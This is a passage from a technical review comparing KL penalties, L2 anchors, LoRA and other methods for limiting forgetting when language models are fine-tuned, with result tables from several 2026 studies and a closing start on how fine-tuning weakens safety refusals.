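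*RL's Razor* contains similar evidence. Its language models trained with reinforcement learning stayed closer to the base model than those trained with SFT, even without a KL penalty. A simplified version of the algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like the full one, while SimPO, which learns from a fixed set of right and wrong answers, behaved like SFT.

One of Chen and colleagues' results complicates the explanation based on closest distributions. They tried SFT on correct answers written by the initial model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers produces exactly the correct distribution closest to the model's own in reverse KL. Yet for a similar gain on the task, this kind of SFT caused significantly more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

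The likely reason is that a dataset contains only a sample of the distribution. Two passes at a high learning rate can make the model nearly certain of those answers and move it far from the distribution they came from. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting, but even after ten passes the model didn't reach the same task score. Generating new answers at the start of each pass reduced forgetting substantially. So training on data close to the base model doesn't guarantee that the tuned model will be close to it.

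Chen and colleagues illustrate their explanation with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the model is a single bell curve, it has to stretch or slide towards the new task, and training with forward KL loses slightly less of the overlap with the old curve than training with reverse KL (0.64 against 0.70). If the model already has two bell curves, reverse KL moves one to the new task and leaves the other largely intact, while training with forward KL at a high learning rate loses 0.12 of the overlap with the old curve. Both KLs here measure distance to the new target, so the result doesn't show which direction works better in an anchor.

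### A weaker relationship on documents

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, checked whether KL on the training data predicts forgetting when a chat model learns from raw documents. They used 5,000 synthetic news passages that contradict what the model knows and 3,226 biomedical documents. For each combination of model and documents they had six fine-tuned models, from which they computed the correlation between KL and the loss on two benchmarks:

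| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | news | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | news | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the news passages, models with more drift tended to forget more. On the biomedical documents, the relationship was often reversed. But with six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge the small sample. The table gives reason to doubt that KL always predicts forgetting well, but it can't show that the two are unrelated.

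There was also less change to predict on the biomedical documents. Plain fine-tuning on them left Llama's instruction-following score unchanged at 85.25, whereas fine-tuning on the news passages cut it to 68.11. Raw documents may also be a poor place to measure KL for this purpose, because a model can change how it continues a news article without changing much in how it answers a user, or the reverse.

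The gain each ability had received from post-training was a better predictor of which abilities would suffer. In each model, Padmanabhan and colleagues compared the drop in score on each of seven benchmarks with the original gain from post-training. The correlations were 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in Qwen3-8B. Instruction following, mathematics and programming had gained the most from post-training and lost the most afterwards. The chat model's score appears in both differences, so errors in it inflate the correlation, but the pattern is also clear in the raw numbers. A single KL figure can't predict which abilities will suffer, because it is the same for every ability.

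### Learning 8,000 new facts

Correlations across runs can't show which penalty to use, since a penalty can lower KL without preserving abilities. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared the penalties directly.

They first asked Qwen 2.5-1.5B simple questions, such as which country a place is in, 20 times each with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts kept out of training.

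Under plain SFT, accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93% in the first pass or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. Training on known facts alone ended with accuracy at about 96%, so the unknown facts caused the drop.

Their KL penalty was a forward KL on the training examples with λ = 1. The reference model was a snapshot taken after one pass over the known facts, so it had learned the format but nothing new. This choice mattered. With the untouched base model as the reference, the model learned new facts much more slowly and retained fewer old ones than with any other snapshot they tried. The L2 anchor also pulled towards a snapshot. These are the final accuracies:

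| Method | Settings tried | Held-out facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | | 0.780 | 0.946 |
| Weight decay | six strengths | 0.804 | 0.909 |
| L2 anchor | strength matched to the KL gradient | 0.809 | 0.949 |
| EWC | several strengths | 0.826 | 0.948 |
| LoRA | ranks 16 and 64 | 0.834 | 0.948 |
| KL penalty | several values of λ, temperature and snapshot | 0.908 | 0.934 |

The KL penalty recovered about 13 of the 15 points that plain SFT lost, and the L2 anchor recovered about 3. No method that acted on the weights exceeded 0.834 while still learning the new facts.

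The comparison was not fair to the L2 anchor. According to the table's caption, each baseline is shown at its best setting, but the appendix gives only one strength for L2, which Kaplan and colleagues chose so that its gradient matched the KL penalty's in size. Matching the gradients' size doesn't make the two penalties constrain the model equally, because the gradients grow at different rates as the model drifts and push the weights in different directions. The L2 run also learned slightly more new facts than plain SFT, so the anchor was apparently too weak to hinder learning. The KL run scored 1.2 points lower than plain SFT on new facts, and an L2 anchor strong enough to cause the same drop might have retained more.

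A stronger L2 anchor probably wouldn't have retained enough to match the KL penalty. In a related experiment, Kaplan and colleagues found that raising the L2 strength reduced forgetting only by impairing the learning of new facts. They give no figures for L2, but they do for EWC, which they describe as following the same pattern. At λ = 10⁵, EWC retained 86.9% of the held-out facts and learned only 44.4% of the new ones. It retained fewer old facts than the KL penalty even at that setting, and even with the advantage of Fisher values computed on known facts. If the L2 anchor behaves the same way, no choice of λ would close a ten-point gap.

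The test suited a KL penalty on task text unusually well because half of the training examples were known facts of the same kinds as the held-out ones, such as the countries of places and the languages of books. On those examples, the KL penalty acted much like a penalty on replay text that closely matched the test. Shi and colleagues measured KL on short answers about new facts, without this overlap, and their penalty barely reduced the decline in instruction following.

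The scores may also understate how much the KL penalty interferes with learning, because a new fact can count as learned while the model still gives substantial probability to another answer. Suppose the snapshot gave a wrong answer a probability of 1, and the only other possible answer is the new one. With λ = 1, a temperature of 0.5 and the KL multiplied by the square of the temperature, as in this experiment, the loss at a single position is lowest when the new answer has a probability of about 0.63. Without the penalty, that probability would be 1. Accuracy would be the same in both cases, because the new answer is still the most likely one.

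Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison between plain SFT and the KL penalty on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Accuracy on held-out facts ended at 85% to 86% with plain SFT and about 95% with the KL penalty. They also trained the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, where held-out accuracy was 79.5% with plain SFT and 85.2% with the KL penalty. These runs show that the KL penalty also helps with larger models and with data other than lists of facts. None of them included an L2 anchor, so the KL and L2 penalties were compared only on the 1.5B model.

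### Why similar facts interfere

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between facts about similar things. To test this, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had plausible names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million invented places, the plausible names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the identifiers never lowered it by more than about 4 at any scale.

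They then made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a plausible name with random ones, and measured how similar the base model's internal representation of each kind was to its representations of real cities. With 10,000 invented places, forgetting rose in step with similarity:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Points forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
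| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Plausible name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

If forgetting came from a general shortage of storage, a random identifier should have done as much damage as a plausible name. The damage should also have been equal if forgetting came from SFT teaching the model to answer confidently whether or not it knows, since both kinds of examples train the model to give an answer about an unknown place.

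Their theory treats the model as a memory that links a vector k for each subject to an output vector u for its answer. One training step on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\;\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are dot products. The last factor is the overlap between the new subject and the old one. Suppose learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece by 5 relative to Italy when the question is about Bergadena. If the vectors have length 1 and an overlap of 0.71, the same update raises Greece by 3.55 relative to Italy when the question is about Milan. With an overlap of 0.45, it raises Greece by 2.25. If Italy was ahead by 3 for Milan before the update, the model now gets Milan wrong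 at an overlap of 0.71 but still gets it right at 0.45.

An L2 anchor doesn't account for this difference, because the size of the weight change, $\eta\,\|u_a-\bar u\|\,\|k_j\|$, doesn't contain the old subject's vector. It therefore penalizes an update that endangers the stored fact about Milan as much as an update of equal size that endangers no stored fact. A KL penalty acts on the scores, and when its text includes questions about similar places, it directly opposes the unwanted rise in the score for Greece. This is the same contrast as between the identity matrix and the Fisher matrix, applied to stored facts.

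With 10,000 plausible names, the L2 anchor left forgetting near 10 points, about the same as plain SFT. A KL penalty on only the reference model's 76 most likely tokens at each position cut forgetting to about 3 points, while the same penalty on 76 random tokens left it at about 10. So the benefit depends on preserving the probabilities of plausible answers, and adding some other penalty doesn't replace that.

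The theory is a simplification because it treats the subject vectors as fixed during training, but they moved in the experiments. Midway through the network, the representations of held-out places drifted by about 11% under plain SFT on plausible names, and by about 5% with the KL penalty or with random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues use the theory to predict which facts are more at risk, not how many a model will lose.

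### A comparison on image generation

Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, found no difference in retention between the penalties. They used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both answers questions about images and generates images, and taught it to draw in an anime style. Every run used LoRA at rank 32. Besides KL and L2-SP they tried logit matching, which penalises the squared difference between the two models' logits:

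| Penalty | Weight change (%) | Distance from the style | Text perplexity | Image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | | 13.71 | 1785 |
| None | 1.55 | 0.155 | 13.67 | 1783 |
| L2-SP | 0.60 | 0.139 | 14.05 | 1781 |
| Logit matching | 1.14 | 0.216 | 13.70 | 1798 |
| KL | 1.57 | 0.108 | 13.78 | 1796 |

The weight change is the length of the change in the weights divided by the length of the original weights. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better. The distance from the style measures how much generated images differ from real ones. The standard errors are about 0.21 for perplexity, 31 for image understanding and 0.01 for style.

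The run with no penalty showed no measurable forgetting, so there was none for the penalties to prevent, and we can't determine from this experiment which penalty retains more. The results do show that weight distance is only loosely related to retention. L2-SP cut the weight change by 61% and had the worst text perplexity of the four runs, though by only 1.6 standard errors. With the KL penalty, the weights moved as far as they did with no penalty.

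KL also appears to have taught the style best, but again the tuning was uneven. Colasurdo and colleagues tried five values of λ for KL and used 0.5 in this comparison, but they don't report the strength of the L2-SP penalty. At λ = 1, KL's distance from the style was 0.205, worse than with either L2-SP or no penalty. On another measure of style, which checks whether images change in the intended direction, L2-SP scored slightly higher than KL (0.164 against 0.153). Each figure comes from a single training run.

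A second experiment did produce severe forgetting. Colasurdo and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter on Welsh text and then continued training it on the anime images. Perplexity on ordinary English text rose from 12.16 after the Welsh run to 229.8 after the image run. When they added a KL penalty on English text to the image run, it ended at 13.53, and the model learned the style just as well. They tried only KL here, though testing L2-SP would have been informative because there was so much forgetting to prevent.

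### Where an L2 anchor may still be worthwhile

An L2 anchor takes less compute and memory than a KL penalty because it doesn't need a second forward pass or a second set of logits. For a team with long sequences, a large vocabulary or training software that can't run a second model, that may be reason enough to choose L2.

An L2 anchor is also worth considering when a developer lacks suitable text for a KL penalty. A KL penalty needs examples of the behaviour it should protect, and a developer may not have them or may not know which abilities users rely on. An L2 anchor restrains the weights in every direction, including those that affect abilities nobody thought to test. That is why it beat a KL penalty computed on task text in the earlier example with two weight directions, but no experiment described here compares the two on a language model with a full sweep of both penalties.

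But other low-overhead methods can retain more than the L2 anchor. In the facts experiment, LoRA at rank 64 did so while learning as many new facts, and it needed no penalty. If the fine-tuning is meant to teach a format rather than new facts, freezing most of the model can work even better. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, the model kept 93.1% of the held-out facts, more than with the KL penalty. It answered 94.6% of the known training facts correctly but learned only 1% of the new ones.

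## Why does a KL penalty sometimes fail to preserve abilities?

In several experiments, a KL penalty on the fine-tuning examples either failed to protect a model's other abilities or protected them only by stopping the model from learning the task. There are three likely reasons. The penalty weight λ was often too low. The penalty covered only task text, while much of the damage appeared on other text. And a single λ restrains the tokens a model needs to learn as strongly as those it could ignore. No experiment has fully separated these explanations.

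### Software-agent recordings

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 recordings of a software agent fixing reported bugs. The plain SFT and KL runs below each trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter for 32 steps, about one pass over the data. The target test was 89 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports. Three other tests measured retention: GPQA Diamond (advanced science), BFCL (tool use over several turns) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

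| Run | Drift | Bugs fixed (of 89) | Science (of 198) | Tool use (of 200) | Programming (of 120) | Average of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 | 60.6 |
| Plain SFT | 0.073 | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 | 55.9 |
| Forward KL, λ = 0.1 | 0.043 | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 | 54.7 |
| Forward KL, λ = 1.86 | 0.006 | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 | 61.0 |

A KL penalty with λ = 0.1 reduced drift, but the average score was slightly lower than with plain SFT. Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed KL penalty reduces drift but does not guarantee that the model keeps its abilities.

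The reported average mixes the target task with three retention tests. The retention tests alone average 60.6% for the base model, 52.4% for plain SFT and 51.6% at λ = 0.1. If we treat each question as an independent draw, the difference between plain SFT and λ = 0.1 has a standard error of about 3 points. These results are therefore consistent with the penalty recovering 5 of the 8 points that plain SFT lost, or making the loss several points worse.

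A stronger penalty improved retention in the run at λ = 1.86. This run was a control for another method, and its loss was 0.35 times the SFT loss plus 0.65 times the forward KL. The three retention tests averaged 62.6%, 10 points above plain SFT, a difference of more than three standard errors. But the model fixed four fewer bugs than before training, so the stronger penalty improved retention while eliminating the gain on the target task. The science score also stayed 11 questions below the base model's, but a high programming score offset this in the average.

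These results come from one random seed, so the standard errors don't account for differences between training runs. About half of the 89 problems used for the target score came from a set chosen because other models often solved them, and the model could retry failed problems only in that set. Li and colleagues describe the score as suitable for comparing their own runs with each other, but not with published SWE-bench results.

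On the second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the retention tests averaged 64.6% before training, 52.2% after plain SFT and 60.4% after SFT with a penalty of λ = 0.1. This difference is not visible in the four-test average, which includes the target task, because the penalised model did poorly on that task. Its much shorter training may explain both its better retention and its failure to learn the task.

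### Finance, science and artificial mathematics

Chavan and colleagues tried a reverse KL on the answer tokens while training all the weights of Qwen3-8B. The training data were financial questions and science problems, with worked reasoning before each answer. General ability is the average of five benchmarks, on which the base model scored 78.0%:

| Task | λ | Task accuracy (%) | General ability (%) |
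|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0 | 73.4 | 23.6 |
| Finance | 0.001 | 73.4 | 23.2 |
| Finance | 0.01 | 71.3 | 21.3 |
| Finance | 0.1 | 66.0 | 10.6 |
| Science | 0.001 | 81.7 | 62.5 |
| Science | 0.01 | 79.7 | 60.1 |
| Science | 0.1 | 75.9 | 64.3 |

The finance results are hard to explain as an ordinary trade-off. At λ = 0.1, task accuracy fell below the base model's 70.5%, while the programming score dropped from 24.4% to zero and school mathematics from 41.8% to 14.2%. A working anchor should move the model back towards the base model, which scored higher on all three. Chavan and colleagues don't report drift for these runs, so it is unclear whether the penalty kept predictions close to the base model's even on the financial answers.

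The science sweep has no run at λ = 0, so its results have to be compared with plain SFT from the paper's main experiments. There, training on science lowered the average of four of these benchmarks by 29 points. In the KL sweep, the same average fell by 15 to 21 points. The comparison leaves out the fifth benchmark, MMLU-Pro, because its base scores were very different in the two sets of results. The penalty may have helped on science, but much of the improvement appears even at λ = 0.001, which suggests that something else differed between the experiments.

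Wang and colleagues saw a similar failure with a reverse KL penalty at λ = 0.2. On iGSM, their artificial mathematics problems, plain SFT raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 100% accuracy but reduced its average on six general benchmarks from 57.1% to 1.7%. Adding the KL penalty raised that average only to 11.9% and lowered iGSM accuracy to 60.6%. Plain SFT at a tenth of the usual learning rate was far better on both measures.

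One proposed explanation is that the task loss persistently conflicts with the pull towards a fixed base model. This conflict is real, but it doesn't fully explain the low task score. With a reverse-KL penalty at λ = 0.2, a demonstrated token with a base probability of 0.01 has an optimal probability of about 0.82. A model that reached this probability would still usually choose the demonstrated token, although its errors could accumulate over a long solution.

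On medical calculations, the Qwen model trained with a KL penalty scored 35.6% on the task and 9.2% on general benchmarks, compared with 57.4% and 2.6% for plain SFT. The paper's table lists the same task score and several of the same benchmark scores for the KL run on Llama 3.2. This is probably a copying error, so the Llama result can't count as a replication.

### Reconciling the results

A KL penalty on task text nearly eliminated forgetting in Riemer and colleagues' experiments at IBM. The analog-circuit study is a weaker counterexample than it may seem, because the penalty's 2.71-point gain over plain SFT was on a test of circuit knowledge, the subject of the training. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 113 million tokens of questions, reasoning and answers derived from 20 textbooks. The finished model scored 84.59% on that test, 15.67 points above its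 starting score.

That test measures how well the model learned the subject. The model could also still carry out an amplifier-design task, but that is another circuit problem. Neither result is evidence that the model kept its unrelated abilities.

The experiments that did measure retention differ in several ways:

| Source | Weights trained | Training text | KL direction and λ | Effect on general abilities |
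|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemer and colleagues | LoRA | short answers | reverse, 0.001–0.1 | forgetting fell from 15.4 points to about zero |
| Li and colleagues | LoRA | agent recordings | forward, 0.1 | no clear change |
| Li and colleagues | LoRA | agent recordings | forward, 1.86 | average recovered, but the target score fell |
| Chavan and colleagues | all | financial reasoning | reverse, 0.001–0.1 | losses grew with λ |
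| Wang and colleagues | all | mathematics solutions | reverse, 0.2 | recovered 10 of 55 points lost |

LoRA can't fully explain why the penalty sometimes works, because a weak penalty failed with LoRA on the agent recordings. LoRA may still matter, since both studies that trained all the weights had severe damage that the penalty did little to repair. Nobody has compared LoRA with training all the weights on the same task and with the same penalty. The direction of the KL doesn't explain the difference either, because reverse KL has both succeeded and failed.

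Differences in the penalty's effective strength could explain more of the difference in results. Riemer and colleagues' program may have summed the KL over each answer, which could have made their penalty much stronger than its coefficient suggests. Li and colleagues found better retention when they raised λ from 0.1 to 1.86. But strength alone doesn't explain why the finance model got worse as λ rose. Extending the sweep to λ = 1 or 10 would show whether that trend reverses.

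A high learning rate is another plausible cause. Chavan and colleagues trained all the weights at 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the rate at which Wang and colleagues' plain SFT retained most abilities. In a separate test on the finance data, plain SFT reached its highest task accuracy at the lowest of three rates, 10⁻⁵. Chavan and colleagues didn't repeat the KL sweep at that rate, so the penalty may have failed only because the learning rate was too high.

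The tasks also differ in length and difficulty. In the IBM tasks, the model wrote a headline, a question or a short reply. The later studies trained models on long solutions and agent recordings, many of them generated by other models. Averaging over a long answer can hide where the model changed. An average drift of 0.043 nats per token could mean that every prediction moved by 0.043, or that one in twenty moved by 0.86 and the rest stayed the same. None of the experiments varies only answer length, so its effect is untested.

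Every penalty in the table used task text, so the choice of text doesn't explain why one succeeded and the others failed, though it could still explain much of the remaining damage. *MIXSD* (2026) describes teaching small models facts about invented people and places, and it shows why a model fails on unrelated prompts. After plain SFT on a large set of these facts, half of Qwen3-1.7B's errors on MMLU contained invented names from the training data. Nearly all the others were short, template-like answers with no reasoning. A penalty on the invented facts would never have compared predictions on the MMLU questions. KL on general text might have penalised this behaviour, but it wasn't tried in the studies where KL failed.

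### One λ for every token

A uniform λ creates a problem even when the penalty is correctly implemented and measured on suitable text. Suppose an agent recording contains two tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 0.05. One selects the file that contains the bug, and the other is an unusual choice of word in a comment. With a forward KL, the blended target gives these probabilities to both:

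| λ | Target for the file choice | Target for the word choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1.86 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The weak penalty makes the model imitate the comment almost as strongly as plain SFT would. The strong penalty avoids that, but leaves the correct file with a probability of only 0.38. λ has to be below about 1.1 for the file's target probability to exceed 0.5. A developer would prefer a low λ for the file and a high λ for the comment.

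Li and colleagues designed PG-SFT (privilege-guided SFT) to choose the strength separately for each turn of the agent. Before training, they run the base model twice on each turn, the second time with a hint that reveals the action the agent is about to take. If the hint makes the demonstrated tokens much more likely, those tokens follow largely from the action, and the method trains on them more strongly.

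Let $b_t$ be the base model's probability for the demonstrated token at position t without the hint, and $s_t$ its probability with the hint. The weight on the demonstration for the whole turn is

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_t \max(s_t-b_t,\,0)}{\sum_t (1-b_t)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the increases in probability, and the denominator is the largest possible total increase. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 without the hint and 0.95, 0.8 and 0.4 with it, the increases are 0.05, 0.6 and 0. Their sum is 0.65 out of a possible 1.4, so α is 0.46. The loss for that turn is α times the SFT loss plus (1 − α) times the forward KL.

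PG-SFT is therefore still a KL penalty, and usually a strong one. The median α was 0.244, equivalent to a λ of about 3.1, but a tenth of the turns had a λ below 0.65. On Qwen3.5-4B, PG-SFT fixed 59 bugs, as many as plain SFT, and averaged 60.7% on the retention tests, about the same as the base model. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it fixed 27 bugs, compared with 31 for plain SFT and 18 for the base model, and averaged 64.0% on retention.

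These are the best combined results in the study. PG-SFT and the run with a fixed λ of 1.86 both give the demonstrations an average weight of about 0.35 per token, so comparing them is meant to show that choosing the right turns matters. PG-SFT fixed nine more bugs, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the fixed penalty had the higher average on the three retention tests.

The two runs are also imperfectly matched. Li and colleagues give a formula for the average α that accounts for how little there is to learn from a turn whose demonstrated tokens are already likely. Their experiment instead used a simple average over tokens, and the fixed-strength model drifted slightly less (0.0057 against 0.0080 nats). A more direct test would keep the same α values but shuffle them between turns. If PG-SFT still did better, the benefit would come from the hint identifying useful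 turns, not merely from having a range of strengths.

### Weighting or masking tokens

Anchored SFT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, adds a forward KL term to an SFT loss that gives improbable tokens less weight. But those tokens may include the decisions that the model needs to learn. When Li and colleagues used the probability weighting without a KL term, Qwen3.5-4B fixed 40 bugs, down from 54 before training. They found that the heavily weighted tokens were often filler or fixed parts of the tool format. In Wang and colleagues' medical experiment, the same weighting raised Qwen's task accuracy from 13.3% to 14.5%, while plain SFT raised it to 57.4%.

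A KL term can't restore a task signal that the weighting has removed. Anchored SFT may still work despite these failures on tasks whose answers are already fairly probable, and Zhu and colleagues' results favoured it. But neither of these later experiments tests the complete method, so it is unclear whether Anchored SFT would avoid the losses seen on agent recordings.

Token masking removes the SFT loss from selected tokens. Wang and colleagues tested a version that masks tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. A model trained this way on iGSM scored 59.4% on the task and 50.8% on general benchmarks. A model trained this way on medical calculations scored only 14.7% on the task, so the masked tokens probably contained most of what it needed to learn.

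Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, use the model's predictions during training to decide which tokens to mask. In each batch they select the 20% of tokens where the model is least certain and the 20% where it has drifted furthest from the reference model. About half of the selected tokens are in both groups, so the method masks roughly 27% of all tokens. On those tokens, it replaces the SFT loss with a reverse KL and a term that encourages varied predictions, each with a coefficient of 0.05.

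They trained on 3,000 mathematics solutions and compared this with applying both terms to every token alongside the full SFT loss. These are average accuracies on four mathematics competitions:

| Method | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| Plain SFT | 41.0 | 39.1 |
| Both terms on every token | 39.2 | 40.5 |
| Masking, with both terms on masked tokens | 41.7 | 43.1 |

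The selective version did better than the uniform one on both models, which supports the idea that a penalty should act more strongly on some tokens than on others. But the test covered only the subject the models were trained on. Liu and colleagues also trained separate models on tool use and tested them on tool use. Neither experiment shows whether masking preserves unrelated abilities.

In one control, masking a random 10% of tokens reduced accuracy on the AIME competition from 46.3% to 35.0%. This large drop is surprising because masking about 27% of tokens selectively did almost no harm. The difference supports the selective choice of tokens, but a repeat with several seeds would make the evidence more convincing.

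### Limiting each update

Proximal SFT uses a rule from reinforcement learning that compares the current probability of each demonstrated token with its probability under a recent copy of the model. Once the ratio exceeds a limit, training stops raising that token's probability. At the usual limit of 1.28, a token that starts at 0.01 needs about 16 refreshes of the copy to reach 0.5. Because the copy is updated along with the model, the rule limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can end up from the base model.

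In Li and colleagues' experiments, Proximal SFT kept retention close to the base model's, at 60.1% on Qwen3.5-4B and 63.5% on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. But it fixed fewer bugs than the base models did, with 53 against 54 on Qwen3.5-4B and 12 against 18 on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. It also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, fifty times lower than the other methods' rate, so the clipping may have had little to do with the retention. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, where the learning rates matched, Proximal SFT raised Qwen3-4B's score from 29.7% to 38.6% but left Qwen3-8B's at its starting level.

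In Anchored Learning, Wang and colleagues move the training target in stages. They first train an ordinary SFT model, then return to the base model and train it towards a mixture of its own current predictions and the SFT model's. After each round, they form a new mixture using the updated model. The default is five rounds, with equal weight on the two models' logits.

| Model and task | Plain SFT, low learning rate: task / general (%) | Anchored Learning: task / general (%) |
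|---|---|---|
| Qwen, iGSM | 93.0 / 49.6 | 93.6 / 53.3 |
| Qwen, medical | 54.4 / 47.8 | 56.3 / 51.1 |
| Llama, iGSM | 64.8 / 42.4 | 99.4 / 44.1 |
| Llama, instructions | 64.2 / 40.3 | 60.0 / 43.0 |

The method did better than low-rate SFT on both measures in the first three rows. On Qwen the margins are small, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. In a later test, the model was trained on the tasks one after another. Its general performance was slightly lower than with low-rate SFT after the second and third tasks, but it retained more of its performance on the earlier tasks.

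Wang and colleagues' explanation, that each small step keeps the model stable, is incomplete. If every round fitted its target exactly, five rounds would remove all but 1/32 of the original difference in logits between the base model and the SFT model. On task text, the final model would then be almost the same as the SFT model that had lost nearly all its general abilities. The improvement must come from imperfect fitting, from the route the weights take, or from the model's behavior on text outside the training set. Wang and colleagues don't give the learning rate for their own method, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement comes from the moving target or from gentler training. The method also takes about 1.5 to 2 times as long as SFT and requires training an SFT model first.

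### Restricting the weight update

Chavan and colleagues avoid a penalty altogether. Their method, Subspace Tuning, breaks each weight matrix into singular directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies an input along them. It protects the strongest 99% and lets training change only the rest:

$$\Delta W_{\text{applied}}=(I-UU^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I-VV^\top)$$

Here ΔW is the optimiser's proposed update, and U and V contain the protected output and input directions. The projection comes after Adam has computed its step, because projecting the gradient instead would let Adam's separate scaling of each weight move part of the update back into the protected directions. In a small test that projected the gradient, 69% of the final change ended up in those directions.

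Averaged over science, finance, pathology and medicine, plain SFT on Qwen3-8B scored 75.8% on the new tasks and 37.6% on general benchmarks. Subspace Tuning scored 75.7% on the new tasks and 79.6% on general benchmarks, compared with the base model's 81.0% on the latter. Recomputing the protected directions every ten steps raised the task average to 79.5% but lowered the general average to 74.9%. On finance, where every KL coefficient had failed, the version with fixed directions scored 73.0% on the task and 82.3% on general benchmarks.

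This is the strongest result among the alternatives because of the size of the effect, but the cause is uncertain. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the method leaves only 41 input and 41 output directions free, so the update has 1,681 independent numbers, compared with about 262,000 for rank-32 LoRA. A comparison with 41 random directions on each side would show whether choosing the weak directions matters or whether any equally tight restriction would work as well.

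The learning rate matters here too, but Chavan and colleagues used the same rate for every method and say that fully tuned comparisons remain to be done. The benefit of Subspace Tuning also varied between models and training tasks. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it retained more than plain SFT after training on tool use (62.9% against 57.2%), but not after training on science (62.8% against 63.0%).

### Changing the answers

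A KL penalty does not change the demonstrated answers, even when they are extremely improbable under the base model. In *MIXSD*, between 27% and 42% of the tokens in the ordinary factual answers had a base probability below e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. A forward KL penalty with λ = 0.1 would still give each of these tokens a target probability of 0.91.

In the paper's method, the base model rewrites the answers. At each position, it samples the next token using one of two prompts. One includes the correct answer, so the model can express the new fact in its own words. The other contains only the question, so the model writes what it would have written anyway. The mixing rate is the probability of using the question-only prompt. Ordinary SFT then trains on the resulting text, with no KL term.

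At a mixing rate of 0.3, the share of very improbable tokens fell to between 4% and 8%. These are the results after training on a small set of invented facts, with recall of those facts first and the average of five general benchmarks second:

| Model | Base model, general (%) | Plain SFT (%) | Mixing rate 0.3 (%) | Mixing rate 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.5 | 99 / 14.3 | 100 / 39.9 | 97 / 40.3 |
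| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 82.6 | 100 / 43.2 | 94 / 74.3 | 89 / 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 100 / 46.1 | 99 / 70.0 | 97 / 72.4 |

On the 8B model, rewriting the answers removed almost all the measured forgetting while the model still learned 97% of the facts. A mixing rate of 0.7 reduced recall to 73%, since more of the training text came from a model that didn't know the answer. On the 1.7B model, a mixing rate of zero left general performance at 8.6%, worse than plain SFT. Showing the base model the answer and training on what it writes therefore wasn't enough by itself.

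The main experiments don't compare the method with a KL penalty on either the original or the rewritten answers, but they do support the idea that improbable training tokens cause much of the damage. The method is easiest to apply when the base model can write a good answer after seeing the correct one. The model can do this for an invented fact, but it may not be able to for a long agent recording, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Rewriting one command could make its recorded result wrong.

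## Do these penalties preserve safety training and keep unwanted behaviour from spreading?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid dangerous advice. Later fine-tuning can undo this training, just as it can undo skills in mathematics or programming. KL penalties have limited this damage in several experiments, though they often made the model learn less from the new data. There is less evidence on L2 penalties.

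A benchmark for the new task won't reveal this damage. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that researchers have studied how the standard remedies for forgetting affect task performance more than how they affect safety.

### Weakened refusals and emergent misalignment

Experimenters usually measure refusals by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Harmless training data can raise this rate. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that training all of a model's weights on just 100 harmless examples substantially disrupted its refusals. The damage varies between models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), learning to summarise dialogues raised the rate from 1.5% to 23.4% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 1.8% to 2.0% in Gemma-1.1-7B-IT.

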